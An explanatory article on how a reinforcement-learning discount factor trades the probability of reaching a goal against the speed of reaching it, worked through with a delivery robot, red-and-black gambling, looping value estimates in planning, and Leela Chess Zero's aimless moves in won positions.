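# How a discount factor trades the probability of reaching a goal against the speed of reaching it

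## Goals, terminal states and discounted payoffs

A discount factor is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay before it arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. Economists use discount factors to describe how people weigh money now against money later. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, include one in most of their objectives.

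When an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, discounting that reward can make a faster route better even if it fails more often. Without discounting, the objective depends only on the probability of reaching the goal.

### A robot that must leave a building

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses an action at each step, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached the current state.

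A delivery robot starts in an upstairs office and has to reach the street. Its states are the places it can be, and in the office it has two actions, one for each way down.

- **Stairs.** One step brings the robot to the head of the stairs. On the next step it goes down, reaching the lobby with probability 0.9 and falling to pieces with probability 0.1. From the lobby, one more step takes it to the street.
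- **Corridor.** One step brings the robot into the corridor, where two doors look alike. On the next step it goes through the door to a ramp with probability 0.96, and through the door to a storeroom, which locks behind it, with probability 0.04. A gate on the ramp sticks: each push takes a step and lets the robot through to the lobby half the time. From there the street is again one step away.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each possible action. The robot has only one real decision, so its two simplest policies are "take the stairs" and "take the corridor". Tossing a coin in the office to choose between them is another policy. A run is a single passage through the process from the starting state. Two runs of the same policy can turn out differently because what happens at the stairs, the doors and the gate depends on chance.

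The street is the goal state. It is also a terminal state, meaning a state in which the run ends, and so is the heap of parts at the bottom of the stairs. The storeroom is not terminal, since the robot can drive round in it for ever while the clock ticks on. It is a dead end: no policy leads from it to the street. (By that definition the heap of parts is a dead end as well, but there the run is over.)

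Whether a state is a dead end depends on the goal. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how learning agents should choose places to explore, illustrates this with a grid of two isolated rooms. An agent that starts in one room can walk to any tile in that room but none in the other, so every tile in the first room is a dead end for a goal in the second.

### Ending a run and ending it in success

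If the goal is the only ending that carries a reward, only the probability of terminating matters to an undiscounted agent. Otherwise, ending the run is different from ending it in success, and the robot example shows how much this difference can matter.

Suppose a designer mistakenly gives the robot a reward of 1 whenever a run ends, with no discounting. Every run on the stairs ends, with the robot either in the street or broken, so the expected reward for taking the stairs is 1. The expected reward for the corridor is only 0.96, because a robot in the storeroom never finishes. The best policy is therefore to take the stairs. If the designer instead gives 1 for reaching the street and 0 for everything else, the stairs drop to 0.90 and the corridor stays at 0.96, so changing only the reward makes the corridor the better choice.

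Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example with separate endings of this kind, a goal state with reward 1 and a failure state with reward 0. One of their policies always ends the run at the second step but reaches the goal only with some probability p below one. Their main application separates termination from success even further. A language model writes out its reasoning on a problem, and the run ends when the model emits a stop symbol or hits a length limit. Every run therefore terminates, whatever the model does, but only a correct answer earns the reward.

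A length limit also changes what "success probability" means. With unlimited time, the gate on the ramp eventually opens, and the corridor succeeds with probability 0.96. If the building's owner stops every run after ten steps, the robot can push the gate at most seven times, and the probability falls to 0.9525. Success probability, written p, can therefore mean either the chance of ever reaching the goal or the chance of reaching it within a stated limit, and a comparison of two policies has to use the same definition for both.

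### The payoff formula

From here on, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Let the delay T be the number of steps from the start to the goal, so T = 3 for a robot that gets down the stairs without crashing. A successful run is worth γ^T, where γ is the discount factor. A failed run is worth 0, whether the robot crashes or stays in a storeroom forever.

The discounted payoff V_γ of a policy is the average of these amounts over all its runs:

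V_γ = E[γ^T × 1{success}]

Here E stands for the expected value, and 1{success} equals 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. The runs fall into two groups. With probability p a run succeeds and contributes, on average, the expected value of γ^T among successful runs. With probability 1 − p it fails and contributes zero. Adding the two gives

V_γ = p × E[γ^T given success]

The payoff is thus a success probability multiplied by a time factor. The time factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on how long the successful runs take. Set γ to 1 and every γ^T equals 1, however large T is, so the time factor is 1 and

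V_1 = p

That short derivation is the whole basis for the claim that an undiscounted agent is indifferent to time.

Conventions for counting T differ. Yang and colleagues count from zero, as this report does, and write the value of a successful run as γ raised to the number of steps. Ayoub and colleagues number the first action 1 and leave it undiscounted, so they write γ^(T−1), where T is the number of the final action. Their convention divides every payoff by γ, which raises the value of all policies by the same proportion and leaves their ranking at a given γ unchanged.

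The formula holds only if the goal is terminal. Yang and colleagues start from a more general quantity, the discounted count of all visits to the goal, and point out that it reduces to the expected value of γ^T because reaching the goal ends the run. If the robot could stand in the street and collect 1 at every step, a run would be worth γ^T × (1 + γ + γ² + …), or γ^T / (1 − γ). Without discounting, that sum is infinite.

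The formula also includes the indicator 1{success}, which is needed when γ = 1. In that case γ^T does not shrink with delay, so without the indicator the formula could count the robot in the storeroom as a success. For γ below one the indicator is redundant, because a run that never arrives has an infinite delay and γ^T shrinks to zero.

We can calculate the robot's payoffs by working backwards from the street. The lobby is one step away, so it is worth γ. The head of the stairs is worth 0.9γ², and the office, if the robot takes the stairs, is worth 0.9γ³. On the ramp route, a failed push leaves the robot at the gate, so the value R of standing there satisfies R = γ × (½γ + ½R), which gives R = γ² / (2 − γ). Two steps earlier, before the risk of the storeroom, the corridor policy is worth 0.96γ⁴ / (2 − γ).

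| γ | Stairs: time factor | Stairs: payoff (p = 0.90) | Corridor: time factor | Corridor: payoff (p = 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.596 | 0.573 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.873 | 0.951 | 0.913 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.960 |

The stairs have the higher discounted payoff when γ is 0.9, but the corridor does when γ is 0.99. Each route's success probability is the same in every row, so only the time factor changes the ranking. The time factor is the average of γ^T over runs, which differs from γ raised to the average delay. For example, the corridor's successful runs take five steps on average, and 0.9⁵ is 0.590, slightly less than the 0.596 in the table.

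Policies with different probabilities of reaching the goal can have the same discounted payoff. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 0.656 could come from a policy that reaches the goal immediately in 65.6% of runs and never in the rest, or from one that always reaches it in four steps (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656). The payoff V_γ by itself gives only a lower bound on the probability p of reaching the goal, since the time factor cannot exceed one.

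Yang and colleagues prove the more useful result that the chance of arriving within n steps is at least V_γ − γ^(n+1). This holds because runs that arrive within n steps contribute at most their own probability to the payoff, and all later arrivals together contribute at most γ^(n+1). For the stairs at γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees a chance of at least 0.547 of reaching the street within twenty steps. The true chance is 0.90, and those runs all arrive within three steps. Because the bound can be this loose, it is better to measure how often a policy succeeds directly.

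As γ rises towards one, the payoff of any fixed policy approaches its success probability, as the stairs and corridor columns both show. The best discounted payoff for reaching a state also approaches the best undiscounted payoff, even though a different policy may be optimal at each γ (*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, 2018).

### Why anyone discounts

Discounting began in economics as a way to describe preferences about time. *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi) traces the reading of the factor as a rate of impatience back to the economist Irving Fisher. The paper illustrates this reading with a choice between a single reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 at every later step. The immediate reward is worth 1 and the later stream is worth γ / (1 − γ), so the later stream is better when γ is above ½.

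Paul Samuelson introduced the constant discount rate per unit of time for simplicity, according to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*. Fiévet (2022) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson's 1937 paper was mainly about how to measure utility rather than about discounting.

Mathematicians who worked on sequential decisions used discounting for a different purpose, to make totals over an endless horizon finite. Without it, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 both have an infinite total, so their totals can't be used to rank them. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) traces this use from Richard Bellman in 1957 to David Blackwell in 1962.

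Discounting also has a computational benefit. Many algorithms guess the value of each state and then repeatedly update the guesses from one another. When γ is below one, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For example, the value of the robot's storeroom must satisfy v = γv. For γ = 0.9 the only solution is zero, and a wrong guess loses a tenth of its size each round. For γ = 1 every number is a solution, so a program that starts with too high a guess never corrects it. For this kind of reason, *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces a discount factor into the problem of reaching a target while avoiding hazards.

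Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discount factors that are part of the problem from "artificial" ones that are part of the solution method. A discount factor is part of the problem if later rewards are worth less, or if something outside the agent's control may stop it at any step. Of the reasons for discounting, only time preference concerns what the agent's objective should be. The chance of being stopped is a fact about the environment, and discounting to get finite sums or convergence is a computational convenience.

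In a goal-only problem, the undiscounted payoff is always finite because it is a probability. Helping an algorithm converge is still a fair reason to discount, but the discount affects the choice of route in the same way whatever the reason for it. If a designer sets γ = 0.9 only to help the algorithm converge, the robot will still take the stairs and be wrecked in ten of every hundred runs on average, whereas the corridor would have left it in the storeroom in four.

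## How many steps a gain in success probability is worth

The robot takes the stairs at γ = 0.9 and the corridor at γ = 0.99, so somewhere between the two its choice must switch. The calculation is simplest for policies whose successful runs all take the same number of steps, T. The payoff of such a policy is p × γ^T. Suppose a rival policy takes one step more and succeeds with probability p′. It is at least as good when

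p′ × γ^(T+1) ≥ p × γ^T, which means p′ / p ≥ 1/γ

An extra step is worthwhile only if it multiplies the success probability by at least 1/γ, and k extra steps must multiply it by at least 1/γ^k. At γ = 0.99, the factor for one step is about 1.0101. For a policy that succeeds with probability 0.80, one extra step is worthwhile if it raises that probability to at least 0.8081, and ten extra steps are worthwhile if they raise it to at least 0.885.

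The number of extra steps a gain in success probability is worth depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so a percentage point is worth more steps to a policy that usually fails. At γ = 0.99, an improvement from 0.10 to 0.11 is worth nine extra steps, while an improvement from 0.90 to 0.91 is worth only one. Because no probability exceeds one, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.80 can improve by at most a factor of 1.25, which is worth 22 steps at γ = 0.99. If certain success takes 23 steps longer, the discounted agent prefers the policy with a 20% chance of failure.

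Half-lives make these rates easier to picture. The half-life of a reward is the number of steps that halves its value:

half-life = ln(½) / ln(γ)

Doubling the probability of success is worth a delay of about 7 steps at γ = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore values certain success 69 steps from now about the same as a 50% chance of success now.

When an extra step reduces value this little, a learning program can have trouble distinguishing a wasteful move from an efficient one. *C-Learning* (Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent moving around a grid, where a wrong first move adds two steps. At γ = 0.99, which the paper describes as typical, the wrong move still has 98% of the value of the right one. The program has to estimate values to within about 0.01 to be sure of choosing correctly.

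### Two routes with fixed delays

Naderian and colleagues illustrate the conflict between speed and reliability with a mouse that can shorten its way to a goal by passing closer to a cat. To put numbers on a choice of this kind, take two routes:

- **Fast:** succeeds with probability 0.80, and every success takes 5 steps.
- **Safe:** succeeds with probability 0.95, and every success takes 20 steps.

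The safe route raises the success probability by a factor of 0.95/0.80 = 1.1875 and costs 15 steps. Whether that is a good bargain depends on γ:

| γ | Fast: 0.80 × γ^5 | Safe: 0.95 × γ^20 | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.619 | 0.341 | fast |
| 0.99 | 0.761 | 0.777 | safe |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.950 | safe |

The agent is indifferent when the two payoffs are equal. Setting p_fast × γ^T_fast equal to p_safe × γ^T_safe and solving for γ gives the switching point:

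γ* = (p_fast / p_safe)^(1 / (T_safe − T_fast))

Here γ* is (0.80/0.95)^(1/15), or about 0.9886, and at that value both routes have a payoff of 0.755. The fast route has the higher payoff below γ*, and the safe route does above it. The payoffs cross only once because the safe payoff divided by the fast payoff is 1.1875 × γ^15, which rises steadily with γ. If the more reliable route is also at least as quick, it has the higher payoff at every positive γ below one.

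At γ = 0.99, the agent narrowly prefers the safe route, because the gain in success probability is worth 17 extra steps and the safe route takes 15 more than the fast one. If the safe route took 23 steps instead of 20, the agent would choose the fast route and fail four times as often.

The switching point depends only on the ratio of the probabilities and the difference between the delays. Two routes that succeed with probabilities 0.08 and 0.095 have the same switching point as the pair in the table if the delays are again 5 and 20, even though the safe route now succeeds in only 15 more runs per thousand than the fast one, instead of 150. When the ratio is close to one, the switching point can also be very close to one. If the fast route succeeded with probability 0.94 instead of 0.80, γ* would be about 0.9993, and an agent with γ = 0.999 would accept a success probability one percentage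 point lower to save 15 steps.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a switching point exists in their small example, in which the quick policy takes two steps and succeeds with probability p. Its rivals always succeed, but they take one step more with probability 1 − q and two steps more with probability q. A rival therefore matches the quick policy when

p = (1 − q) × γ + q × γ²

If q were zero, the extra delay would always be one step. By the exchange rate, the switching point would then be p itself, because going from p to certainty multiplies the success probability by 1/p. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the switching point is about 0.932.

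### A game of random length

A gambler has 2 units of money, and her goal is to reach 4. Each bet takes one step. She wins an amount equal to her stake with probability 0.6, and otherwise loses the stake. She can stake only whole units and never stakes more than she needs to reach 4. The run ends when she reaches 4 units or has nothing left.

With 1 or 3 units she must stake 1, so her only decision comes when she holds 2. If she stakes both, the run ends after one bet and the payoff is 0.6γ.

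If she stakes 1 at a time, the run can go on for any even number of bets. Write W₁, W₂ and W₃ for the payoff from holding 1, 2 and 3 units. Each is γ times the average of what may follow:

- W₁ = γ × 0.6 × W₂, since a loss ruins her.
- W₃ = γ × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × W₂), since a win reaches the goal.
- W₂ = γ × (0.6 × W₃ + 0.4 × W₁).

Substituting the expressions for W₁ and W₃ into the last line gives W₂ = 0.36γ² + 0.48γ² × W₂, and so

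W₂ = 0.36γ² / (1 − 0.48γ²)

After two bets, she has won both with probability 0.36, lost both with probability 0.16, or returned to 2 units with probability 0.48, in which case the game starts again. Without discounting, the payoff is 0.36/0.52, or 0.692. Each pair of bets ends the run with probability 0.52, so a run lasts 1/0.52 pairs on average, or 3.85 bets. Winning and losing runs have the same average length because, given that a pair ends the run, the chance that she wins is the same for every pair.

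Small stakes therefore raise the success probability from 0.600 to 0.692 and lengthen the game from 1 bet to 3.85 on average.

| γ | Stake 2: 0.6γ | Stake 1 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.477 |
| 0.95 | 0.570 | 0.573 |
| 0.99 | 0.594 | 0.666 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.692 |

The two payoffs are equal when 0.48γ² + 0.6γ = 1, which gives a switching point of about γ = 0.948. Putting the average delays into the formula for fixed delays gives about 0.951, which is slightly too high because the spread in arrival times raises the average of γ^T. At γ = 0.95, small stakes have the higher exact payoff, but the fixed-delay formula would favour the single large bet.

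The same method settles the robot's case: the stairs and the corridor have equal payoffs at γ = 30/31, or about 0.968.

### Bold and timid play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied gamblers' problems of this form in a 1965 book, the main source for Random's *Red and Black*, a chapter of an online text on games of chance. The game is called red-and-black, after the colour bets in roulette. In bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or as much as she needs to reach her target if that is less. In timid play, she stakes the minimum each time. In the game above, staking 2 is bold and staking 1 is timid.

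The classical results concern success probability alone. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, uses the formulation adopted here, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and no other rewards. He proves that timid play is optimal when the chance of winning each bet is at least ½, and credits Dubins and Savage with the proof that bold play is optimal when the chance is at most ½. He adds that bold play is the worst strategy in a favourable game, since the gambler's losses are her opponent's winnings and the opponent faces unfavourable odds. Staking both units at a win chance of 0.6 therefore gives the gambler the lowest probability of success, but it is still the better choice for any γ below 0.948.

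The reason for the reversal at ½ lies in how much money she puts at risk. With a win chance of 0.6, a bet adds on average a fifth of its stake to her holdings. Her final holdings are 4 or 0, so their average is 4 times her success probability:

4 × success probability = 2 + 0.2 × average total staked

Bold play stakes 2 units in total and succeeds with probability 2.4/4 = 0.60. Timid play stakes 3.85 units on average and succeeds with probability 2.77/4 = 0.692. In a favourable game, the gambler raises her chance of success by staking more money in total, which takes time when each stake is small.

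If she wins each bet with probability 0.4, the second term changes sign, and every additional unit staked reduces her chances. Bold play then succeeds with probability 0.40 and takes one bet, while timid play succeeds with probability 0.308 and takes 3.85 bets on average. Bold play is both faster and more likely to succeed, so no discount factor can make timid play better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*, give the same explanation in terms of total stakes and show that bold play is optimal in unfavourable red-and-black for every discount factor from 0 to 1.

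Speed still matters in the unfavourable game as a way of separating strategies that succeed equally often. Random's *Optimal Strategies* shows that such a game has infinitely many strategies with the highest possible success probability. Take a gambler who holds 5 units, needs 8, and wins each bet with probability 0.4. Playing boldly, she stakes 3, and if she loses she has 2 units left and must win two bets in a row. Another optimal strategy is to stake 1 first. She then has 6 units or 4. With 6 she stakes 2, which takes her to the target or back to 4, and with 4 she stakes everything. Both strategies succeed with probability 0.496. Their discounted payoffs are

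- bold: 0.4γ + 0.096γ³
- staking 1 first: 0.4γ² + 0.096γ³

Bold play is better for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, and equally good at γ = 1. *Discounted and Rapid Subfair Red-and-Black* (Klugman, 1977) compares two gamblers. One receives γ^n for reaching the goal on the nth bet. The other first maximises her chance of success, then minimises her expected playing time in the games she wins. The paper shows that when each bet is strictly unfavourable, both gamblers have the same set of optimal strategies.

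This agreement between the discounted and undiscounted gambler depends on even-money bets. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, reviews results for casinos that pay other odds, such as two units for each unit staked. Bold play still gives the best chance of success there whenever the game is unfavourable, but in some of these casinos it does not give the best discounted payoff for some discount factors.

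In a favourable game with larger sums, the gambler can also choose stakes between the bold and the timid. Suppose she holds 20 units, needs 40, and again wins each bet with probability 0.6. The table compares four policies, each with a fixed stake.

| Stake | Success probability | Average number of bets | Payoff at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 0.692 | 3.85 | 0.666 |
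| 4 | 0.884 | 19.2 | 0.736 |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 99.9 | 0.404 |

Timid play makes success almost certain but has the lowest payoff of the four at γ = 0.99. Going from stakes of 4 to stakes of 1 multiplies the success probability by only 1.13 and takes about 80 more bets, which is more than a half-life. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) reaches a similar compromise for favourable casinos. It calls bold play far too risky and considers staking a fixed fraction of the gambler's current money, then switching to bold play once she is close enough to the target.

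Without a minimum bet, a gambler who doesn't discount has no best strategy in a favourable game. *Optimal Strategies* shows that she can bring her success probability as close to one as she likes by making her stakes smaller, so she can improve on any strategy she picks. The number of bets grows without limit as her stakes shrink, and for any fixed γ below one, the discounted payoff from betting a fixed stake falls towards zero as that stake gets smaller.

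### Time already spent

Suppose the gambler starts with 2 units, stakes 1 at a time, and has 2 units again after forty bets. At γ = 0.95, the forty-step delay has reduced the value of reaching the goal, seen from the start of the game, to 13% of what it was. After t steps, the payoff of staking 2 is γ^t × 0.6γ and the payoff of staking 1 is γ^t × W₂. The common factor γ^t cancels, so her best choice is the same as it was at the start.

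For the same reason, a delay before both routes doesn't affect the choice between them. Fast and safe routes of 105 and 120 steps have the same switching point as routes of 5 and 20, since the difference is 15 steps in either case. The agent's patience doesn't depend on how long it has waited or how far away the goal is.

This result requires a constant discount factor. Under a deadline, time already spent does change the decision. If the casino closes after three bets, the gambler's best plan is to stake 1 unit first. If two bets bring her back to 2 units, she has one bet left and must stake both. This plan succeeds with probability 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.648, compared with 0.600 for staking both units immediately. She stakes a different amount with the same 2 units because fewer bets remain. Naderian and colleagues build their method around such policies, which take the number of remaining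 steps as an input along with the state and the goal.

### The length of a step

A discount factor applies per step, so how quickly it discounts rewards over time depends on how long a step lasts. At γ = 0.99, a reward's discounted value halves with about every 69 steps of delay, which is 69 seconds if each step lasts a second and 69 minutes if each lasts a minute.

Halving the length of each step doubles the number of steps on every route. To keep the payoffs the same, the new factor g must satisfy g^(2T) = γ^T for every T, so g = √γ. In general, dividing each step into n equal parts requires replacing γ with its nth root.

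An engineer who changes how often a controller acts without adjusting γ can unintentionally change the agent's behaviour. Suppose a fast route takes 5 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time, while a safe route takes 20 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. If the controller chooses an action once a second with γ = 0.99, the safe route is worth 0.777 and the fast one 0.761, so the agent takes the safe route. If the engineer then has the controller act every half-second but leaves γ at 0.99, the routes take 40 and 10 steps. The safe route is now worth 0.636 and the fast one 0.724, so the agent switches to the fast route and its success rate falls from 95% to 80%, although neither the routes nor their risks have changed. Setting γ to √0.99, or about 0.995, would have kept the original values. The γ at which the two routes are worth the same also changes to its square root, from 0.9886 to 0.9943.

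A step can be an action rather than a unit of time. In the gambling problems, it is a bet, however long the wheel takes to stop. Ayoub and colleagues count each token, the short piece of text a language model produces at a time, as one step. If a different vocabulary divided the same reasoning into twice as many tokens, the same γ would penalise it as though it were twice as long. A designer would have to replace γ with its square root to keep the same balance between brevity and correct answers.

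## The undiscounted agent and its indifference to time

When γ = 1 and only the goal carries a reward, the payoff of a policy is the probability that it ever reaches the goal. Researchers in automated planning call the problem of maximising this probability MAXPROB. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, write the probability as a sum over possible arrival times. If f_t is the probability that the agent first reaches the goal at step t, then

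p = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …

An arrival at step 3 counts as much as one at step 3,000,000.

Planners have a practical reason to maximise only the probability of reaching a goal, because costs can be hard to estimate. *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor. To plan the shutdown by cost, an engineer would have to assign a cost to every adjustment of the control rods and the coolant, and another to a failed shutdown. Maximising the probability of a successful shutdown requires none of these costs. The paper also describes a planning competition in which, for one set of 15 problems, the organisers ran each entrant's policy 100 times per problem and ranked the entrants by the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

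### A maze robot that does not get faster

In a standard textbook exercise on reinforcement learning, a designer trains a robot to run a maze, giving it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After much training, the robot is no better at escaping than before, and the student has to explain why.

Suppose the maze is a straight corridor, ten steps long and closed at one end, where the robot starts. A robot that walks straight to the exit takes ten steps. A robot that tosses a coin before each step to decide between forward and back (except at the closed end, where it can only go forward) takes 100 steps on average. It still escapes with probability 1, because the chance that it is still inside shrinks towards zero as time passes. Both robots therefore have an undiscounted payoff of 1, the highest possible. At γ = 0.99, the expected payoff is 0.904 for the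 direct walk and 0.457 for the random one.

A learning program improves by finding which actions lead to larger rewards, but in this maze every completed run earns the same total. Every action in every cell has a value of 1, since the robot can still escape after taking it. Training may make the robot faster for a while, because if its estimates start at zero, those for cells near the exit rise first and the robot heads towards them. But these differences between cells come from incomplete learning, and they shrink as the estimates improve. A designer who wants a fast robot has to make the reward depend on speed.

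### Two rooms and a robot that never leaves

Indifference to time can also prevent the robot from succeeding at all. Suppose a building has two rooms, A and B, each with an exit to the street and a door to the other room. Using an exit or a door takes one step and never fails, so the robot's best probability of getting out is 1 from each room.

In room A, the exit gives a reward of 1. The door leads to room B, where the value is also 1, so the two actions tie. The same is true in room B. Suppose the robot always chooses the action with the highest value and breaks ties by taking whichever comes first in its list. If the door comes first, the robot will walk back and forth forever and never collect the reward, even though every value in its table is correct and every action it takes is one of the best available.

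This happens because an action's value assumes the agent acts well afterwards. Going through the door once does no harm if the robot then leaves, but the program makes the same choice again in the next room.

Choosing at random between tied actions avoids the problem. A robot that tosses a coin at every step leaves after two steps on average. More generally, suppose it takes the exit with some fixed probability at each step and the door otherwise:

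| Chance of taking the exit at each step | Success probability | Average steps to leave | Payoff at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.980 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.497 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 0 | never leaves | 0 |

The undiscounted payoff stays at 1 as the chance of taking the exit at each step falls, and drops to 0 only when that chance is exactly zero. The discounted payoff declines gradually. A designer who looked only at success probabilities would see no difference between a policy that leaves immediately and one that takes a thousand steps.

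### Too many solutions

The Bellman equations relate the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. For the two rooms without discounting, they are

- V(A) = max(1, V(B))
- V(B) = max(1, V(A))

The 1 in each line is the value of leaving, and the other term is the value of using the door. Setting both values to 1, 2 or 50 solves the equations. Any common value c of at least 1 works, because max(1, c) is then c. A common value below 1 fails, since leaving would be worth more. The rooms cannot have different values. If A had the higher value, the second equation would require B's value to be at least as high as A's.

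A success probability cannot be 50, but a value of 50 still satisfies the equations because each room's inflated value supports the other's. If a program starts with a guess of 2 for both rooms, updating leaves the guesses unchanged, and the door looks better than the exit.

The correct solution is the smallest non-negative one, which repeated updates approach if every non-goal state starts at zero. After n rounds, the value of a state is the best probability of reaching the goal within n steps, so the values rise towards the best probability of ever reaching it. They never exceed any other non-negative solution, because they start at or below it and updating smaller values never gives a larger result than updating larger ones. For the two rooms, the smallest solution is 1, which the program reaches after a single round.

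Any γ below one removes the extra solutions. Leaving takes a step and is worth γ, so the equations become

- V(A) = max(γ, γV(B))
- V(B) = max(γ, γV(A))

The only solution is γ for both rooms. In general, there can be only one solution, because each update shrinks the largest difference between two sets of values but leaves a solution unchanged.

Discounting also breaks the tie between the actions. Leaving immediately is worth γ, while going through the door and then leaving is worth γ². At γ = 0.99 the difference is 0.0099. A program that starts with a wrong guess of 2 for both rooms needs 70 rounds of updates to bring the values down to 0.99.

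### How planners remove the loops

Starting from zero avoids inflated values, but the usual method, value iteration, stores and updates a value for every state, which takes too much memory in large problems. Heuristic search uses less memory by starting from a known initial state with guesses that are never too low. It then follows only the actions that look best, so it may never examine states that only poor actions lead to. The guesses have to be optimistic because one that was too low could make the search miss a good route. In a loop such as the two rooms, though, updating an optimistic guess may never correct it.

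Classical work on stochastic shortest path problems avoids this difficulty by excluding such loops. In practice, its solvers require every action to have a cost, so an agent that loops forever accumulates unlimited cost. In MAXPROB, actions have no cost, so the reactor's operator could insert the control rods and raise them again indefinitely without changing the payoff.

Kolobov and colleagues introduced a method called FRET, short for "Find, Revise, Eliminate Traps". For success probabilities, it works as follows:

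1. Start with optimistic values and update them until they stop changing.
2. Using only the actions that look best, including ties, look for a group of states that lead to one another but never out of the group or to a goal. Such a group is a trap.
3. If other actions lead out of the trap, lower the value of all its states to the value of the best of those actions. If none do, the states are dead ends and get a value of zero.
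4. Repeat until no traps remain.

All the states in a trap can take the same value because the agent can go from any of them to the best way out without losing anything.

In the two rooms, a guess of 2 makes the door look better than the exit in both, so the rooms form a trap. The best action that leads out is an exit, worth 1, so FRET lowers both values to 1. The exits are now among the best actions, so the trap is gone. The paper's six-state example also includes costs. In that example, the starting state's value falls from 4 to 1.5 after FRET removes a trap with no way out, then to the correct value of −0.5 after it removes a loop that the agent can leave.

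Even with correct values, the exit and the door are still tied. FRET breaks the tie by building the policy backwards from the goal. It repeatedly picks a state that has no action yet and assigns it one of the best actions that has some chance of leading to the goal or to a state that already has an action. If it starts with room A, the only such action is the exit. For room B, it can then choose either the exit or the door to A. Both choices guarantee that the robot leaves, although the door takes an extra step. FRET therefore prevents endless loops but doesn't make the agent prefer the faster route.

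The paper tested the method on the competition's 15 Exploding Blocks World problems, using 2 gigabytes of memory. FRET solved the first six and value iteration the first four, and FRET solved the sixth faster than value iteration solved the fourth. The 2012 paper uses the same way of escaping traps in a version of value iteration that reaches the correct success probabilities from any starting values.

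### Chess programs that delay a win

Chess programs that learn only from the results of games face a similar problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with a win, draw or loss as its only reward. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program with the same design. In a position that is already won, many moves may keep the win, including some that bring checkmate no closer. A perfect evaluation would give all these moves the same value, because they lead to the same reward.

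Leela Chess Zero became known for "shuffling", its developers' term for making aimless moves in winning positions. In May 2020 they added a "moves left head", a neural network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), they hoped the program's search would use this prediction to find shorter routes to a win, both in normal play and when generating training games. They also hoped that training on those games would teach the network to avoid shuffling even without the new output, and they expected the prediction to help the program manage its time on the clock.

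The change did not immediately affect play because, according to the release notes for *lc0 v0.26.0-rc1*, the default settings still kept the program from using the prediction to choose moves. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, a list of the program's settings, describes how the preference for speed works. The program scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. By default, it takes the length of the game into account only when the score is above 0.80 or below −0.80. It then adds a bonus of at most 0.03 for a shorter win or a longer loss.

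This bonus limits how much winning probability the program will give up for speed. A certain win scores 2 more than a certain loss, so 0.03 corresponds to 1.5 percentage points of winning probability if the alternative is a loss, or 3 points if it is a draw. A constant discount factor sets no such limit, because a long enough delay can outweigh any improvement in the chance of success.

There is little published evidence of how well the new output works. In the forum discussion *Lc0 Game Length*, brianr wrote that it did not appear to make the program stronger but tended to reduce its "trolling", another name for the aimless moves. This is one user's impression, without match results to support it.

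Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, measured how often Leela Chess Zero threw away a win or a draw. They used endgame tablebases, which record the result of perfect play from every position with only a few pieces left. The test covered nine kinds of endgame with three or four pieces, and included every distinct legal position in which at least one move would change the result. They compared a network from very early in training with a much stronger one from the same series. Each network chose moves first by itself and then with a search of 400 simulations per move. Added up over the nine endgames, about 20.7 million positions in all, the results were:

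| Player | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network alone | 2,062,448 | 10.0% |
| Weak network with search | 171,949 | 0.83% |
| Strong network alone | 47,586 | 0.23% |
| Strong network with search | 714 | 0.003% |

More than half of the 714 remaining mistakes came from endgames with a king and pawn on each side. With the strong network and search, the program made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames.

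A mistake here is a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Haque and colleagues say that the program does not have to choose the quickest win, so their figures don't show how much it delays. A program could make no mistakes by this measure and still never win. With a king and rook against a lone king, it could keep moving the rook away and back, holding a winning position each time, just as an agent could keep walking between the two rooms. The paper leaves for future work how often the program moves further from checkmate while keeping the win, and whether this risks a draw under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

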